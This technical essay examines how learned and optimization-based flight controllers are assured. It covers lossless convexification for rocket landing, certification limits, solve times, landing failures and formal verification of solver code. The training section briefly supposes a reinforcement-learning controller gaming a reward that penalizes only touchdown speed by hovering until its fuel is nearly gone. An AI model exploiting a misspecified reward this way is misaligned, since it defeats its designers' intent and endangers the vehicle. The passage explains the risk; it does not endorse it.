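# Assuring learned controllers: lessons from certified autonomous flight control

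## What it means to assure a flight controller

A flight controller is the part of an aircraft, rocket or spacecraft that turns measurements into commands for the engines and control surfaces. Assuring one means assembling the evidence and argument that justify confidence in its safety. Engineers have mostly written controllers as equations and then as code, so an inspector could ask what each line did. An inspector can't examine a learned controller this way because it is a function, usually a neural network (a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps), whose parameters come from training.

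Control engineers prove theorems about algorithms, such as those that plan rocket landings. Aviation authorities approve software under standards such as DO-178C, which governs airliner software. Both approaches assume that someone can state what the controller computes and why, which is only partly possible for a learned controller. How much of the existing assurance carries over to a learned controller depends on the network and on what that assurance covered originally, which is often less than the word "certified" suggests.

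### The control loop

As a rocket stage descends toward a landing pad, its sensors (accelerometers, gyroscopes, a radar altimeter and a satellite receiver) give noisy, partly overlapping readings. A filter combines them into a state estimate of the vehicle's position, velocity, attitude and remaining mass. Guidance uses the estimate to compute a path to the pad. Many times a second, a faster inner loop compares that path with where the vehicle is and corrects the difference through the actuators (the engine's throttle valve, the gimbal that tilts the engine, and the fins). The vehicle moves, the sensors take new readings, and the cycle repeats.

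*Advances in Trajectory Optimization for Space Vehicle Control* (Malyuta, Yu and colleagues, 2021) defines "guidance" as generating the trajectory and "navigation" as estimating the state. These definitions can mislead readers used to the everyday meanings, because a navigation system in this sense estimates where the vehicle is but does not determine where it goes.

The division between guidance and the inner loop is not fixed. Malyuta, Reynolds and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization for Trajectory Generation*, point out that a planner which keeps recomputing the path from fresh measurements already acts as a feedback controller, an approach called model predictive control. The same tutorial gives two reasons for planning a path that obeys the vehicle's equations of motion, rather than a rough path for the inner loop to correct. Some constraints, such as keeping a sensor pointed at its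 target while the vehicle tilts to steer, are very hard to meet with feedback alone. A flyable path also leaves the inner loop much less error to correct.

A neural network can sit at several places in this loop. In perception, it turns a camera image into part of the state estimate, such as an aircraft's sideways offset from the runway centreline. In guidance, it maps the state estimate to a path, or directly to the thrust a planner would have computed. In control, it replaces the inner loop and drives the actuators. The network's place in the loop determines how quickly an error can do harm. Other components have perhaps a few seconds to detect a bad path, but a bad elevator command acts at once. A perception error also carries through to everything downstream, including any safety check that relies on the same estimate.

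Neural networks can also be used on an aircraft without controlling it. In December 2025 Brazil's civil aviation authority, ANAC, issued a special condition (a rule for a feature that the general regulations did not foresee) when it approved a runway-overrun alert for an Embraer aircraft. The alert warns pilots that the aircraft may not stop within the remaining runway, and small neural networks calculate the numbers it uses. The networks are "frozen", meaning their parameters no longer change, and the system has no authority over the controls. The approval settles little about a network whose output moves the elevator, because an error in the alert would cause a false or missing warning while the pilot goes on flying.

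### How training sets the parameters

Supervised learning needs inputs paired with correct outputs. For a landing controller, engineers can run a slow, trusted planner on the ground for many thousands of starting states and record the thrust u that it computes for each state x. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ so that its output π(x) matches the recorded thrust, for instance by minimizing the sum of ‖π(x) − u‖² over the recorded pairs.

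Reinforcement learning trains the network without giving it the correct answers. The network flies a simulated vehicle, and a scoring rule assigns a reward at each step, for example by adding points for a soft touchdown and subtracting points for fuel burned. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to raise the expected total reward over the flight.

Engineers can check a supervised network against the planner it learned from and measure how far it strays. Its weakness is that small errors add up and carry the vehicle off the planner's paths, into states for which the training set may hold no examples. A network trained by reinforcement learning is trained on the states that its own commands lead to, at least in the simulator, but engineers have no list of right answers to check it against. The reward only approximates what they want: if it penalizes touchdown speed and nothing else,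 the network can hover until the tanks are almost dry without penalty. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) did not add reinforcement learning to its concept paper on AI until the draft it released for comment in June 2026.

### Two senses of "certified"

In mathematics, a certificate is an object that lets anyone check a claim without trusting whoever made it. Suppose a rocket is falling at 100 metres per second and its engine can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second, net of gravity. Stopping takes v²/2a = 1,000 metres. If the rocket is 800 metres up, no sequence of throttle settings will land it softly, and this calculation proves it without checking the infinitely many possible flights one by one. Solvers for convex optimization, which minimizes a bowl-shaped function over a set without dents or holes, produce certificates for much more complex problems.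 When no solution exists, such a solver returns a set of weights, and multiplying the constraints by these weights and adding them together gives a contradiction.

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets its airworthiness rules. It covers the whole product, including the compiled code, the computer it runs on, the tests, and the records of who checked what. A theorem about the algorithm is at most one part of the evidence.

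Convex rocket-landing guidance has mathematical certificates because lossless convexification replaces the landing problem with a convex one whose solution provably solves the original. Having these certificates does not make the guidance certified for flight. Cohen, Feron and Garoche (2020) observed in *Verification and Validation of Convex Optimization Algorithms for Model Predictive Control* that optimization algorithms were already flying, citing the landings of SpaceX's Falcon 9 and Blue Origin's New Shepard, but judged that these algorithms still lacked the level of qualification that civil aircraft or crewed rocket flight requires.

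That judgment seems to stand in late 2026, because there is no sign of a public approval since. *Microsecond-Class Powered-Descent Optimization via Exact Condensation and Strong Convex Regularization* (2026) treats optimization-based guidance as credible by now, but adds that flying it on board takes "more than mathematical solvability". The public record is weak evidence, though, since companies publish little about their guidance. Even Malyuta and colleagues, who developed lossless convexification, could only hypothesize that the Falcon 9 landing algorithm is closely related to it.

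There is also a legal reason why rockets could fly such guidance first. These boosters land with nobody aboard, and US law does not require aircraft-style certification even for commercial rockets that carry crew. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition, an operator must tell its crew in writing that the United States government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying them. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Human Space Flight* pages describe this regime as informed consent, and it extends to paying passengers. NASA does certify vehicles, but its process and the FAA's certification of aircraft rest on different laws and apply different standards, as the Ground Based Space Matters blog post *Space Safety Certifications* explains. A rocket "certified for crew" has therefore not passed the certification an airliner must pass. NASA plans a crewed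 Moon landing for 2028, after a test mission in 2027, according to Beckinger (2026), in *How NASA's Artemis III Lander Test Will Pave Way for Moon Landings*, and that landing would presumably fall under NASA's process.

The European rules for learned components in aircraft are unfinished. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, and in September 2026 it had not yet responded to the public comments (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

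### The properties to look for

It is more useful to compare controllers by which property someone has shown, and for which inputs, than by whether they are "certified", because that word is too coarse.

*FOMTools* (2026), which presents software that writes solver code automatically, distinguishes worst-case verification, which covers every input in a stated set, from probabilistic verification, which covers inputs drawn at random. The tool checks its generated code against a reference on sampled inputs. This catches many mistakes, but the assurance it gives is limited. A thousand independent samples without a failure show, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent, and only if the samples resemble real flight conditions. Any of the six properties below can be verified in either way.

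An assured flight controller should return either a feasible answer, meaning one that satisfies every constraint, such as thrust limits and fuel, or a proof that none exists. A lander that has burned too much fuel to reach its planned site should get that proof at once, while it can still divert to a nearer one. Convex solvers return one or the other. Malyuta and colleagues note that no algorithm guarantees either for nonconvex problems in general. When a search finds no path, nobody can tell whether none exists or the search failed to find it.

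According to the survey by Malyuta and colleagues, second-order cone programs are the widest class of optimization problem that solvers can handle reliably enough for a spacecraft in the near term. Constraints in these programs may limit the length of a vector, as when total thrust must stay below a maximum. *Customized Interior-Point Methods Solver for Embedded Real-Time Convex Optimization* (2025) presents a solver for this class that is meant for small onboard computers and has built-in detection of infeasible problems. A plain neural network, however, returns a command for every input and can't report that a problem is infeasible unless someone adds that output.

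Assuring a flight controller includes showing that its computing time is bounded. *A Survey on Convex Optimization for Guidance and Control of Vehicular Systems* (2023) reports that one tailored solver, running on a radiation-hardened flight processor, took roughly 0.7 seconds to find an optimal trajectory for a single candidate flight time or determine that none was feasible. In that time, a rocket falling at 100 metres per second drops another 70 metres. When the solver ran in the background, it took about 2.5 seconds. Computing quickly enough is harder on space hardware than desktop experience suggests. For example, the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021 with a processor that was some twenty years old.

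For a convex problem, an engineer can calculate in advance how many arithmetic operations will be enough to reach a given accuracy. The engineer must still work out how long those operations could take on a particular chip, and the longest time seen in testing may not be the longest possible. Bounding the running time is easier for a feedforward network, one without internal loops, than for any solver, because the network performs the same arithmetic for every input.

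Assuring a flight controller includes tracing each requirement to code. If a requirement forbids throttling the engine below 40 percent during the burn, an inspector should be able to find the line that enforces it and the test that tries to break it. Every piece of code should also serve a requirement. Training a network breaks this chain because no single parameter represents the 40 percent limit. Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA's early answer, called "learning assurance", was to move the burden of proof to the training data and the learning process. The requirement then has to trace to a data set, and it is much less obvious which data set would meet it than which line of code would.

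A flight controller should be robust to disturbed inputs. An altimeter error of half a metre, for example, should not swing the thrust command from one side to the other. More precisely, for every x′ within a distance δ of x, the command π(x′) should stay within ε of π(x), where engineers state δ and ε beforehand. Neural networks are known for violating this condition, but controllers that use optimization can violate it too. If the cost function is nearly flat around its minimum, many different commands have almost the same cost, and the best one can change a lot when the input barely changes. *Microsecond-Class Powered-Descent Optimization via Exact Condensation and Strong Convex Regularization* describes this drift in the direction of control for a landing problem and prevents it by making the cost strongly convex, with a single minimum.

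*Closed-loop safety* means that the vehicle never leaves the safe set, from any allowed starting state and under any disturbance up to a stated size. It is a property of the controller and the vehicle together, and none of the properties so far implies it. An autopilot can command a permissible bank angle at every instant and still rock the aircraft from side to side in growing swings. A planner may return a feasible path in every cycle until the vehicle, deviating slightly from its model, reaches a state from which no feasible path remains. Optimal plans are especially prone to this because they tend to run along the edge of the constraints.

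Cohen and colleagues used a computer to prove that their solver returns a feasible, nearly optimal answer within a fixed number of iterations. They acknowledge that they did not examine the requirements on the controlled vehicle's behaviour. Runtime assurance, in which a monitor can replace or alter an untrusted controller's commands during flight, addresses closed-loop safety directly.

*Known limits of validity.* If engineers have assured a landing controller for winds up to 15 metres per second, they should state that limit and provide a way to detect stronger winds. Such a set of conditions is usually called the operational design domain. Theorems have similar conditions. The iteration bound of Cohen and colleagues, for example, is proved only for starting states within a stated radius, and a few lines of code can check whether the current state is within it.

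The boundary is harder to draw for a learned controller, because its training set is a collection of points and nobody has proved where, between or beyond those points, the network stops being right. According to EASA's 2021 paper, as quoted by Aviation Today, the main challenge is to guarantee that training on sampled data carries over to unseen operational data. A network trained only on dry runways in daylight will still return a centreline offset for a snow-covered runway at dusk, in the same format and with no error message.

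## Landing a rocket by solving a convex optimization problem

A rocket on its final descent needs a plan for how hard to thrust, and in which direction, at every moment until touchdown. In 2007 Behçet Açıkmeşe and Scott Ploen of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) showed how to find the most fuel-efficient plan by convex optimization, even though the original problem is not convex. Their method, lossless convexification, has one of the strongest guarantees in flight control, so it is a good example for studying the limits of mathematical guarantees.

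### The landing problem

The simplest useful model treats the vehicle as a point with position r, velocity v and mass m, under gravity g and a thrust vector T:

v′ = g + T/m

m′ = −α‖T‖

The prime means rate of change, ‖T‖ is the size of the thrust, and the constant α converts thrust into propellant burned per second. The vehicle gets lighter as it burns propellant, so the same thrust accelerates it more near the end than at the start.

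A plan must start at the vehicle's current position and velocity, end at rest on the target, and burn no more propellant than the tanks hold. A glide-slope constraint keeps the vehicle inside a cone that opens upward from the landing point, so that it doesn't fly in low over boulders or pass through the ground. The thrust must stay between a minimum ρ₁ and a maximum ρ₂. Among all plans that meet these conditions, the planner looks for the one with the smallest total thrust over time, ∫‖T‖dt, with no fixed flight time.

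Fuel matters here mainly because it limits how far the vehicle can travel to reach its target. *Minimum-Landing-Error Powered-Descent Guidance for Mars Landing Using Convex Optimization* (Blackmore, Açikmeşe and Scharf, 2010) gives an example. A 1,905 kg lander, including 400 kg of propellant, starts its burn 1,500 metres up and about 2 km to the side of the target. It is falling at 75 metres per second and moving away from the target at 100 metres per second. Its engines deliver between 4,972 and 13,260 newtons. The best plan takes 78.4 seconds and burns 399.4 kg of propellant. That leaves only 600 grams, so a planner that found only a fairly good path would have missed the target.

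The Apollo lunar modules and the Mars rovers Curiosity and Perseverance landed with polynomial guidance, according to *Sequential Convex Programming for 6-DoF Powered Descent Guidance* (Uzun, Açıkmeşe and Carson, 2025). Closed-form formulas like these are quick to evaluate but ignore the constraints, so the computer has to check each path afterwards and reject those that violate them. Blackmore and colleagues cite earlier work in which this approach shrank the region from which a lander could reach its target by a factor of ten or more.

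### Why a minimum thrust makes the problem nonconvex

Rocket engines burn unstably at very low thrust, and a lander typically cannot shut off its descent engines once they ignite. The planner must therefore keep thrust above a minimum.

In a convex set, the midpoint between any two allowed choices is also allowed. The allowed thrusts of an engine with a 40 percent minimum are not convex. The engine may thrust at 50 percent to the left or to the right, but the midpoint of the two is zero thrust, which is not allowed. With only an upper limit, the allowed thrusts would form a solid ball, which is convex, but the minimum leaves a thick shell with a hole in the middle. A solver that improves a plan in small steps can end up on one side of the hole while a better plan lies on the other, and it cannot detect this by checking only nearby plans.

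A second problem is that the equations of motion divide the thrust by the mass, and both are unknowns. Convex optimization requires equations to be linear in the unknowns.

### Lossless convexification, step by step

Açıkmeşe and Ploen remove the hole by adding a slack variable, Γ. The limits that applied to the thrust now apply to Γ, so ρ₁ ≤ Γ ≤ ρ₂, and the thrust itself only has to satisfy ‖T‖ ≤ Γ. Propellant use now depends on Γ, with m′ = −αΓ, and the planner minimizes ∫Γdt. In effect, the vehicle burns enough propellant for a thrust of Γ but may produce less. The two choices from before, 50 percent left and 50 percent right, both have Γ at 50 percent. Their average is zero thrust with Γ at 50 percent, which the new constraints allow.

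The relaxed problem allows solutions that no real rocket could fly, such as burning propellant at 50 percent throttle while producing no thrust. The theorem has to show that the best solution is never one of these.

Substituting u = T/m, σ = Γ/m and z = ln m removes the division by mass and makes the equations of motion linear: v′ = g + u and z′ = −ασ. But the limits on Γ become curves, ρ₁e^(−z) ≤ σ ≤ ρ₂e^(−z), and the upper limit is not convex. Blackmore and colleagues replace the upper curve with a tangent line and the lower one with a parabola. They fit both at the mass the vehicle would have if it had burned at full thrust from the start. The real mass is never below that, and for such masses both replacements exclude a few thrusts that the engine could deliver but allow none that it could not. In the Mars example, the tangent excludes about 0.1 percent of the maximum thrust at touchdown,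 where the gap is widest, so calling the method "lossless" is a very slight overstatement.

The planner then divides the flight into time steps, with 55 grid points in the Mars example, and imposes the constraints at those points. Every constraint is now either linear or a limit on the length of a vector, so the problem is a second-order cone program. The flight time is fixed each time the program is solved, so the planner searches for the best flight time by solving the program repeatedly with different values.

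The proof that the relaxation is exact uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem from the 1950s about optimal control. The principle assigns each state variable a price at each moment, which measures how much a small change in that variable would be worth to the final result. An optimal control must at almost every moment maximize an expression called the Hamiltonian, which combines the direct cost of the control with its effect on the priced variables. For the relaxed landing problem, the part of the Hamiltonian that depends on the control is

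(λ₀ − αλ₃)Γ + (λ₂·T)/m

where λ₂ is the price of velocity, λ₃ the price of mass, and λ₀ a constant weight on fuel. Fix Γ for the moment. The expression is then linear in T, and T may lie anywhere in a ball of radius Γ. A linear function on a ball is largest on the surface, at the point in the direction of λ₂. The best T therefore has length exactly Γ, and the thrust that the vehicle pays for is the thrust it gets.

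This argument fails only where λ₂ is zero, because T then does not affect the expression. But λ₂ is a linear function of time, so it can be zero at one instant at most, unless it is zero throughout the flight. If it were zero throughout, the costate for position would also be zero, and so would the costate for mass, because the final mass is free. Since the flight time is also free, the Hamiltonian must be zero at touchdown, which leaves λ₀Γ = 0. Γ is at least ρ₁, which is positive, so λ₀ would have to be zero. Then λ₀ and all the costates would be zero, which the maximum principle rules out.

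The Hamiltonian is also linear in Γ, and the full proof shows that thrust is at its minimum or maximum for practically the whole flight. For the Mars example, the fuel figures imply about 59 seconds at full thrust and 19 at the minimum. The proof establishes that a fuel-optimal landing does not need the unphysically gentle thrust that the relaxed problem allows.

### The conditions of the theorem

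The 2007 proof holds only if the path stays strictly inside the glide-slope cone until the vehicle lands, which the original statement did not say. Blackmore and colleagues pointed this out three years later and extended the proof to paths that touch the cone at a single instant. All the Mars landings they computed, from a wide range of starting states, met this condition. They could also construct cases in which the best path runs along the cone for a while. The thrust limits held in those cases too, but they had no proof that this must happen.

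This can be avoided for any single landing. The relaxed problem allows every plan that the original allows, and others too, so its lowest cost cannot be higher than the original's. If the computed plan has ‖T‖ = Γ throughout, the original problem also allows it, and no allowed plan can have a lower cost. The equality is therefore a certificate in the strict sense, because anyone with the solution can check it by comparing the two numbers, without knowing anything about the maximum principle.

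Malyuta and colleagues state two further conditions for a more general version of the theorem. The first is that the controls must be able to move the vehicle from any state to any other, which holds for a point mass that can thrust in all directions. The second concerns how the final cost relates to the final constraints, and it can fail when the flight time is fixed in advance and too long. The vehicle then has more time than it can use at minimum thrust, and the relaxed solution may use less than the minimum thrust for the whole flight.

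Each new constraint needs its own proof. For example, a lander's cameras must keep the landing site in view, which limits how far the vehicle may tilt and so where its thrust may point. *Lossless Convexification of Powered-Descent Guidance with Non-Convex Thrust Bound and Pointing Constraints* (Carson, Açıkmeşe and Blackmore, 2011) extended the theorem to such limits, again for paths strictly inside the allowed region. In the paper's example, a 2,000 kg Mars lander that can throttle between 20 and 80 percent needs 200.1 kg of fuel if it may tilt freely. A 90-degree limit raises this only to 201.8 kg, but a 45-degree limit raises it to 222.3 kg and lengthens the flight from about 45 seconds to 57. In JPL's test flights, a pointing limit and a speed limit were active at the same time, a combination the theory did not cover until *Real-time Optimization in Aerospace Systems* (Dueri, 2018).

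The theorem also applies to continuous time, whereas computers solve the problem on a grid of time points. In *Revisiting Lossless Convexification*, Luo, Echigo and Açıkmeşe (2024) give examples in which the grid solution breaks the minimum-thrust limit at one, several or all of the points. They also prove that, except in the overlong flights just described, an arbitrarily small change to the equations of motion ensures that the solution breaks the limit at no more than n − 1 grid points, where n is the number of state variables. With three coordinates of position and three of velocity, n is 6, so the solution breaks the limit at five points at most, however fine the grid. For overlong flights, they propose splitting the flight in two and searching for the best moment to switch.

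Their theorem leaves out the glide slope and the changing mass, so it does not quite cover the Mars example either. The guarantee is weaker with a pointing limit. *Discrete lossless convexification for pointing constraints* (2025) proves a similar bound for thrust in two dimensions, but in three the bound becomes infinite unless the designer replaces the round pointing cone with one that has flat faces. The paper still reports violations at only a few time steps. In practice, these probably do little harm. The engine delivers its minimum thrust where the plan called for less, the vehicle strays slightly, and the inner loop or the next plan corrects it. However, this is an engineering judgement that the theorem does not prove.

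### What a convex solver guarantees

Once the problem is a second-order cone program, the solver is guaranteed, as described earlier, to return within a bounded amount of work either a feasible plan or a certificate that none exists. Malyuta and colleagues add that the plan is guaranteed to be the global optimum and that the solver needs no initial guess.

Being able to solve the problem without a rough starting trajectory is an easily underrated advantage. Methods that need one depend on someone having foreseen roughly the situation the lander is in, and a lander can come off its parachute in an unexpected place.

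In the second half of the Mars example, Blackmore and colleagues give the lander an extra 40 metres per second of sideways speed. The solver certifies that the target is out of reach, because getting there would take at least 414 kg of propellant and the tanks hold 400. Their extended method then finds the nearest point the lander can reach. It needs two rounds because the proof that the relaxation is exact assumes the planner minimizes fuel. When the planner minimizes distance instead, wasting propellant may carry no penalty, and the relaxed solution can again burn more propellant than its thrust requires. So the first round finds the smallest achievable miss distance, and the second finds the plan that achieves it with the least propellant. The lander comes down safely 404 metres from the target with empty tanks.

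These guarantees apply to one cone program with a fixed flight time. The search over flight times relies on the cost having a single local minimum as the flight time varies. Blackmore and colleagues tested this for the nearest-point problem but did not prove it. From 100 random starting states, the search always came within 1.8 percent of the best flight time. This is good evidence, but not a proof like those behind the fixed-time guarantees. The code that implements the algorithm also needs its own proof, because a bound on the algorithm's iterations does not show that the code is correct.

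### Sequential methods for six degrees of freedom

A real rocket rotates, so it has six degrees of freedom instead of a point mass's three. Its engine is attached to its body, so the direction of the thrust depends on the rocket's attitude. The equations of motion therefore contain products of unknowns, and air resistance adds more nonlinear terms. Some requirements apply only under certain conditions, such as keeping a sensor pointed at the landing site when the rocket is below a given altitude. No known relaxation makes the whole problem exactly convex.

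When parts of the landing problem are nonconvex, engineers can use sequential convex programming. The computer starts with a guessed trajectory and replaces each nonconvex part with a linear approximation around it. It then solves the resulting convex problem, usually with a limit or penalty on how far the solution may move from the guess, because the approximation is accurate only nearby. Each solution becomes the next guess until the trajectory stops changing. The early approximate problems may have no solution, so many versions let the trajectory miss the target at first but penalize the miss.

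Each of the convex solver's guarantees holds only within a single round. Malyuta and colleagues write that successive convexification, one of the main methods of this type, has "fewer runtime guarantees". Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *Fuel-optimal Boost-Back Guidance via Successive Convexification with a Terminal Constraint* that its rounds are proven to converge to a stationary point only under particular rules for limiting the steps. A stationary point is a plan that no small change improves, but a quite different plan may be much better. There is generally no useful bound on the number of rounds known in advance, and the outcome can depend on the first guess. The infeasibility certificate is weakened most, because a round with no solution proves only that the approximation around one guess has none.

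A trajectory can also violate constraints between grid points. According to Uzun and colleagues, earlier landing algorithms of this family enforced limits along the path only at the grid points. Their method adds up any violation over each whole interval and drives the total to zero, which prevents violations between grid points. It still finds only a local optimum.

### Solve times

In 2010, solving the Mars example took 14.3 seconds on a 2.4 GHz MacBook Pro, including 23 steps of the search over flight times. That is too slow for a lander that is already falling. Faster processors explain part of the speedup since then, and solvers written for one specific problem explain much of the rest.

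Two studies from the summer of 2026, by the same four engineers in Beijing, report the shortest solve times. *Microsecond-Class Powered-Descent Optimization* averages less than a tenth of a millisecond, but its test problem has a fixed mass, a fixed flight time and no minimum thrust, so it is already convex and doesn't need lossless convexification. *Submillisecond Sequential Convex Optimization for Powered Landing via Dynamics Condensation and xPIPG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves a harder problem, with changing mass, air drag, a minimum thrust and a free flight time, though still for a point mass.

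| Problem | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mars landing with search over flight time, Blackmore and colleagues | 2.4 GHz MacBook Pro | 14.3 s |
| Landing with drag and minimum thrust, general-purpose solver, Li and colleagues | Intel Core i7-10875H | 25 ms (median) |
| The same problem, custom solver, Li and colleagues | Intel Core i7-10875H | 0.374 ms (median), 0.512 ms (99th percentile) |
| Fixed mass, no minimum thrust, *Microsecond-Class Powered-Descent Optimization* | Intel Core i7-10875H | 0.068 ms (mean), 0.128 ms (99th percentile) |

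The i7-10875H is a laptop processor, and flight computers are far slower. Li and colleagues quote about 0.6 seconds for an earlier sequential method on a radiation-hardened processor. A team at the University of Washington solved the landing problem with six degrees of freedom in under one second on the flight computer of NASA's SPLICE project, which develops precision-landing technology. Sprague, in *Onboard decision-making record*, reports that this met NASA's requirement. Sprague also reports that the new solver is about a hundredth the size of its predecessor, which had more than 600,000 lines of code, and this reduction may matter more than the speed to anyone who has to inspect the software.

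None of these times is a worst case. In the tests of the fastest solver, Windows occasionally interrupted the program, which lengthened a solve to about 1.2 milliseconds, nearly twenty times the average.

Li and colleagues also gained some of their speed by giving up part of the guarantee. The theory requires an exact projection onto the set of allowed thrusts, but their code makes a single approximate pass. On 50,000 random inputs, the result fell outside the allowed set in 9.5 percent of cases. They therefore do not claim exact convergence, and their program checks each finished trajectory against the thrust, pointing, fuel and landing limits before accepting it. All 100 trajectories from randomly shifted starting states passed. A much finer check of the main trajectory still found a violation, though a physically negligible one: between two grid points, the thrust dipped 1.7 newtons below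 its minimum of 338,000.

This kind of check does not depend on where the plan came from, so it would work equally well on a plan from a neural network. It can confirm that a plan is feasible in the model, but not that the plan is the best one or, when every plan tested fails, that no feasible plan exists.

### The flight record

JPL first flew lossless convexification on Xombie, a small rocket from Masten Space Systems that took off and landed vertically. *Convex Optimization-based Trajectory Planning and Control* (Açıkmeşe, 2024) describes three campaigns between 2012 and 2014. In the first, Xombie followed trajectories that engineers had computed on the ground. In the second, it computed its own trajectories on board during flight, using GPS for its position. In the third, it replaced GPS with terrain-relative navigation, which matches camera images of the ground to a stored map. One flight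 in 2013 diverted 800 metres sideways on its way down. Adding one source of uncertainty at a time would have made a failure easy to trace.

The methods for six degrees of freedom have been tested less in flight. NASA flew the SPLICE algorithm on New Shepard, Blue Origin's suborbital rocket, in open loop: it computed trajectories but did not steer the rocket. NASA planned closed-loop flights for 2025 on another Masten design, Xogdor. In October 2025, Uzun and colleagues still mentioned only the open-loop test.

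By far the most evidence comes from SpaceX's Falcon 9, whose boosters had landed more than 500 times by the end of 2025. The booster has to find a path to the target in a fraction of a second. *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets*, a short account by Lars Blackmore (2016), who worked on lossless convexification at JPL before he joined SpaceX, explains that SpaceX does this on board with convex optimization, using code from CVXGEN, a program that writes custom solvers. At least 99 percent of touchdowns have to fall within the landing zone, which requires an accuracy of about 10 metres on a drone ship and 30 metres on land at Cape Canaveral. The booster also has to reach zero speed at exactly zero altitude. If it stops too high, it starts to climb again, and the only option is to cut the engines and fall.

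Whether Falcon 9 uses lossless convexification is less certain. Malyuta and colleagues offered the link as a hypothesis in their tutorial. Three years later Açıkmeşe, a co-author of the tutorial, told a NASA audience that the method is an acknowledged key idea behind the landings, citing Blackmore's article. The article doesn't fully support this. It credits the research on lossless convexification with solving the problem for Mars, but then calls landing on Earth "a very different problem", because the atmosphere is a hundred times denser and aerodynamic forces dominate. The theorem's model has no aerodynamic forces, so there is reason to doubt that the theorem applies to Falcon 9 unchanged. The hypothesis is plausible, given who wrote the software, but unconfirmed. The 500 landings show that onboard convex optimization can work routinely, but they are evidence for the whole vehicle and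 do not test the theorem.

### Landings lost for other reasons

The theorem assumes that the vehicle's position, speed and mass are known, and that the engine and other hardware do what the plan requires. Landings have failed because one or the other of these assumptions was false.

In January 2016 a Falcon 9 booster landed near the centre of its drone ship, then fell over and exploded. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said one of the four legs had not locked, possibly because of ice. In December 2018 another booster began to spin on its way back to Cape Canaveral and came down in the sea just offshore. Musk said the hydraulic pump that moves the steering fins had stalled and had no backup. A planner can compute a new path after a fault only if it has information about what the damaged vehicle can still do.

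The Japanese company ispace has lost two lunar landers because their onboard software lacked a correct altitude estimate when it was needed. In April 2023, the first lander's measured altitude jumped when it flew over the rim of a crater and the ground below dropped by about 3 km. According to ispace's findings, published that May, the software classified the sensor as faulty because the jump was too large, and ignored its readings from then on. The lander completed its planned descent nearly at rest, about 5 km above the surface, then kept descending slowly until it ran out of propellant and fell. The second lander crashed in June 2025. ispace traced the crash to a hardware fault in the laser rangefinder, which delivered valid altitudes too late for the lander to slow down enough.

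The choice of planning algorithm makes no difference in these two cases. Given an altitude that is wrong by 5 km, a convex solver returns an optimal plan for the wrong position, along with a valid proof of optimality. Blackmore had named navigation as an unsolved part of precision landing beyond Earth, where there is no GPS. In the first ispace loss, a safeguard against bad sensor data discarded a correct reading. ispace had moved the landing site after the design review, and its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the new approach.

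## Proving that the solver's code does what the theorem says

The guarantees of convex optimization are theorems about algorithms that operate on real numbers, but the flight computer runs a C program. That program rounds almost every result, can read the wrong memory, and may contain coding mistakes such as swapped indices or a forgotten case. Tests can miss these faults.

A recent audit shows how easily this happens. QR factorization splits a matrix into two simpler ones, and numerical programs use it to solve systems of equations. The standard algorithm keeps its errors small even for nearly degenerate matrices. In the summer of 2026, a competition asked for the fastest QR code for graphics processors, and some entrants wrote theirs with AI coding agents. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) ran the five highest-ranked entries,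 which had all passed every accuracy test, on 1,050 new test cases from the competition's own generator. The reference code passed every new case. All five entries failed some, and the winner, which was 107 times faster than the reference code, failed 155.

A proof about the code covers every input that meets the proof's assumptions. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues wrote such a proof for a solver meant for model predictive control, in which the controller replans from each new measurement.

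### Code contracts

The claim {P} C {Q} means that if the precondition P holds before the code C runs, the postcondition Q holds afterwards. P and Q form the code's contract. Cohen and colleagues wrote the contracts as comments in the C source code, using a specification language called ACSL.

One function computes the length of a two-component vector. Its precondition is that it receives the address of two valid numbers. Its postcondition is that the result equals the vector's length and is positive unless the vector is zero. Under the contract, the function also may not change any other memory. The positivity condition matters because a later function divides by this length, and the proof has to rule out division by zero.

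Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, checks a contract by working backwards. Suppose a function ends with the line y = x + 1 and must guarantee y ≤ 1. Then x ≤ 0 must hold just before that line. Frama-C repeats this step back to the start of the function, where the precondition must imply the resulting condition. It passes this implication to Alt-Ergo, an automatic prover. If Alt-Ergo finds no proof, the code may still be correct, but it remains unproven.

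Proving a loop correct also requires an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass preserves. Checking an invariant is much easier than finding one. For a solver, the invariant contains the main idea of the convergence theorem, so Cohen and colleagues wrote the theorem's steps as lemmas, which Alt-Ergo proved. The proof for each piece of code then only has to apply these lemmas. The lemmas rest on handwritten axioms about vectors, matrices and optimization problems. The tools assume these axioms are true, so an inspector has to read them.

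The contract for the whole solver guarantees that the program returns, within a fixed number of iterations, a feasible point whose objective value exceeds the optimum by at most ε. The same tools could in principle prove that a C program computes a neural network's formula correctly. But that program's contract could not guarantee a nearly optimal plan, because no theorem connects the network's trained parameters to the optimum.

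### The ellipsoid method

The solver uses the ellipsoid method, which traps the best solution in a shrinking region. An ellipsoid is a stretched ball, here in n dimensions, where n is the number of unknowns. The method starts with a ball that contains every feasible point and then repeats three steps:

1. Test the centre of the ellipsoid. If it violates a constraint, the slope of that constraint gives a plane through the centre with only infeasible points on one side. If the centre is feasible, the program stores it when it is the best so far, and the slope of the cost gives a plane with no cheaper points on one side.
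2. Discard that half of the ellipsoid.
3. Draw the smallest ellipsoid around the half that remains.

Each new ellipsoid has at most e^(−1/(2(n+1))) times the volume of the last one. That is a reduction of at least 4.4 percent with 10 unknowns, but only about 0.5 percent with 100. The program stops after N iterations and returns the best centre it has stored, where

N = 2n(n+1) ln(RV/(rε))

R is the radius of the starting ball, and r is the radius of some ball that fits inside the feasible set. V is an upper limit on how much the cost can vary over the feasible set, and ε is the excess cost the engineer will accept.

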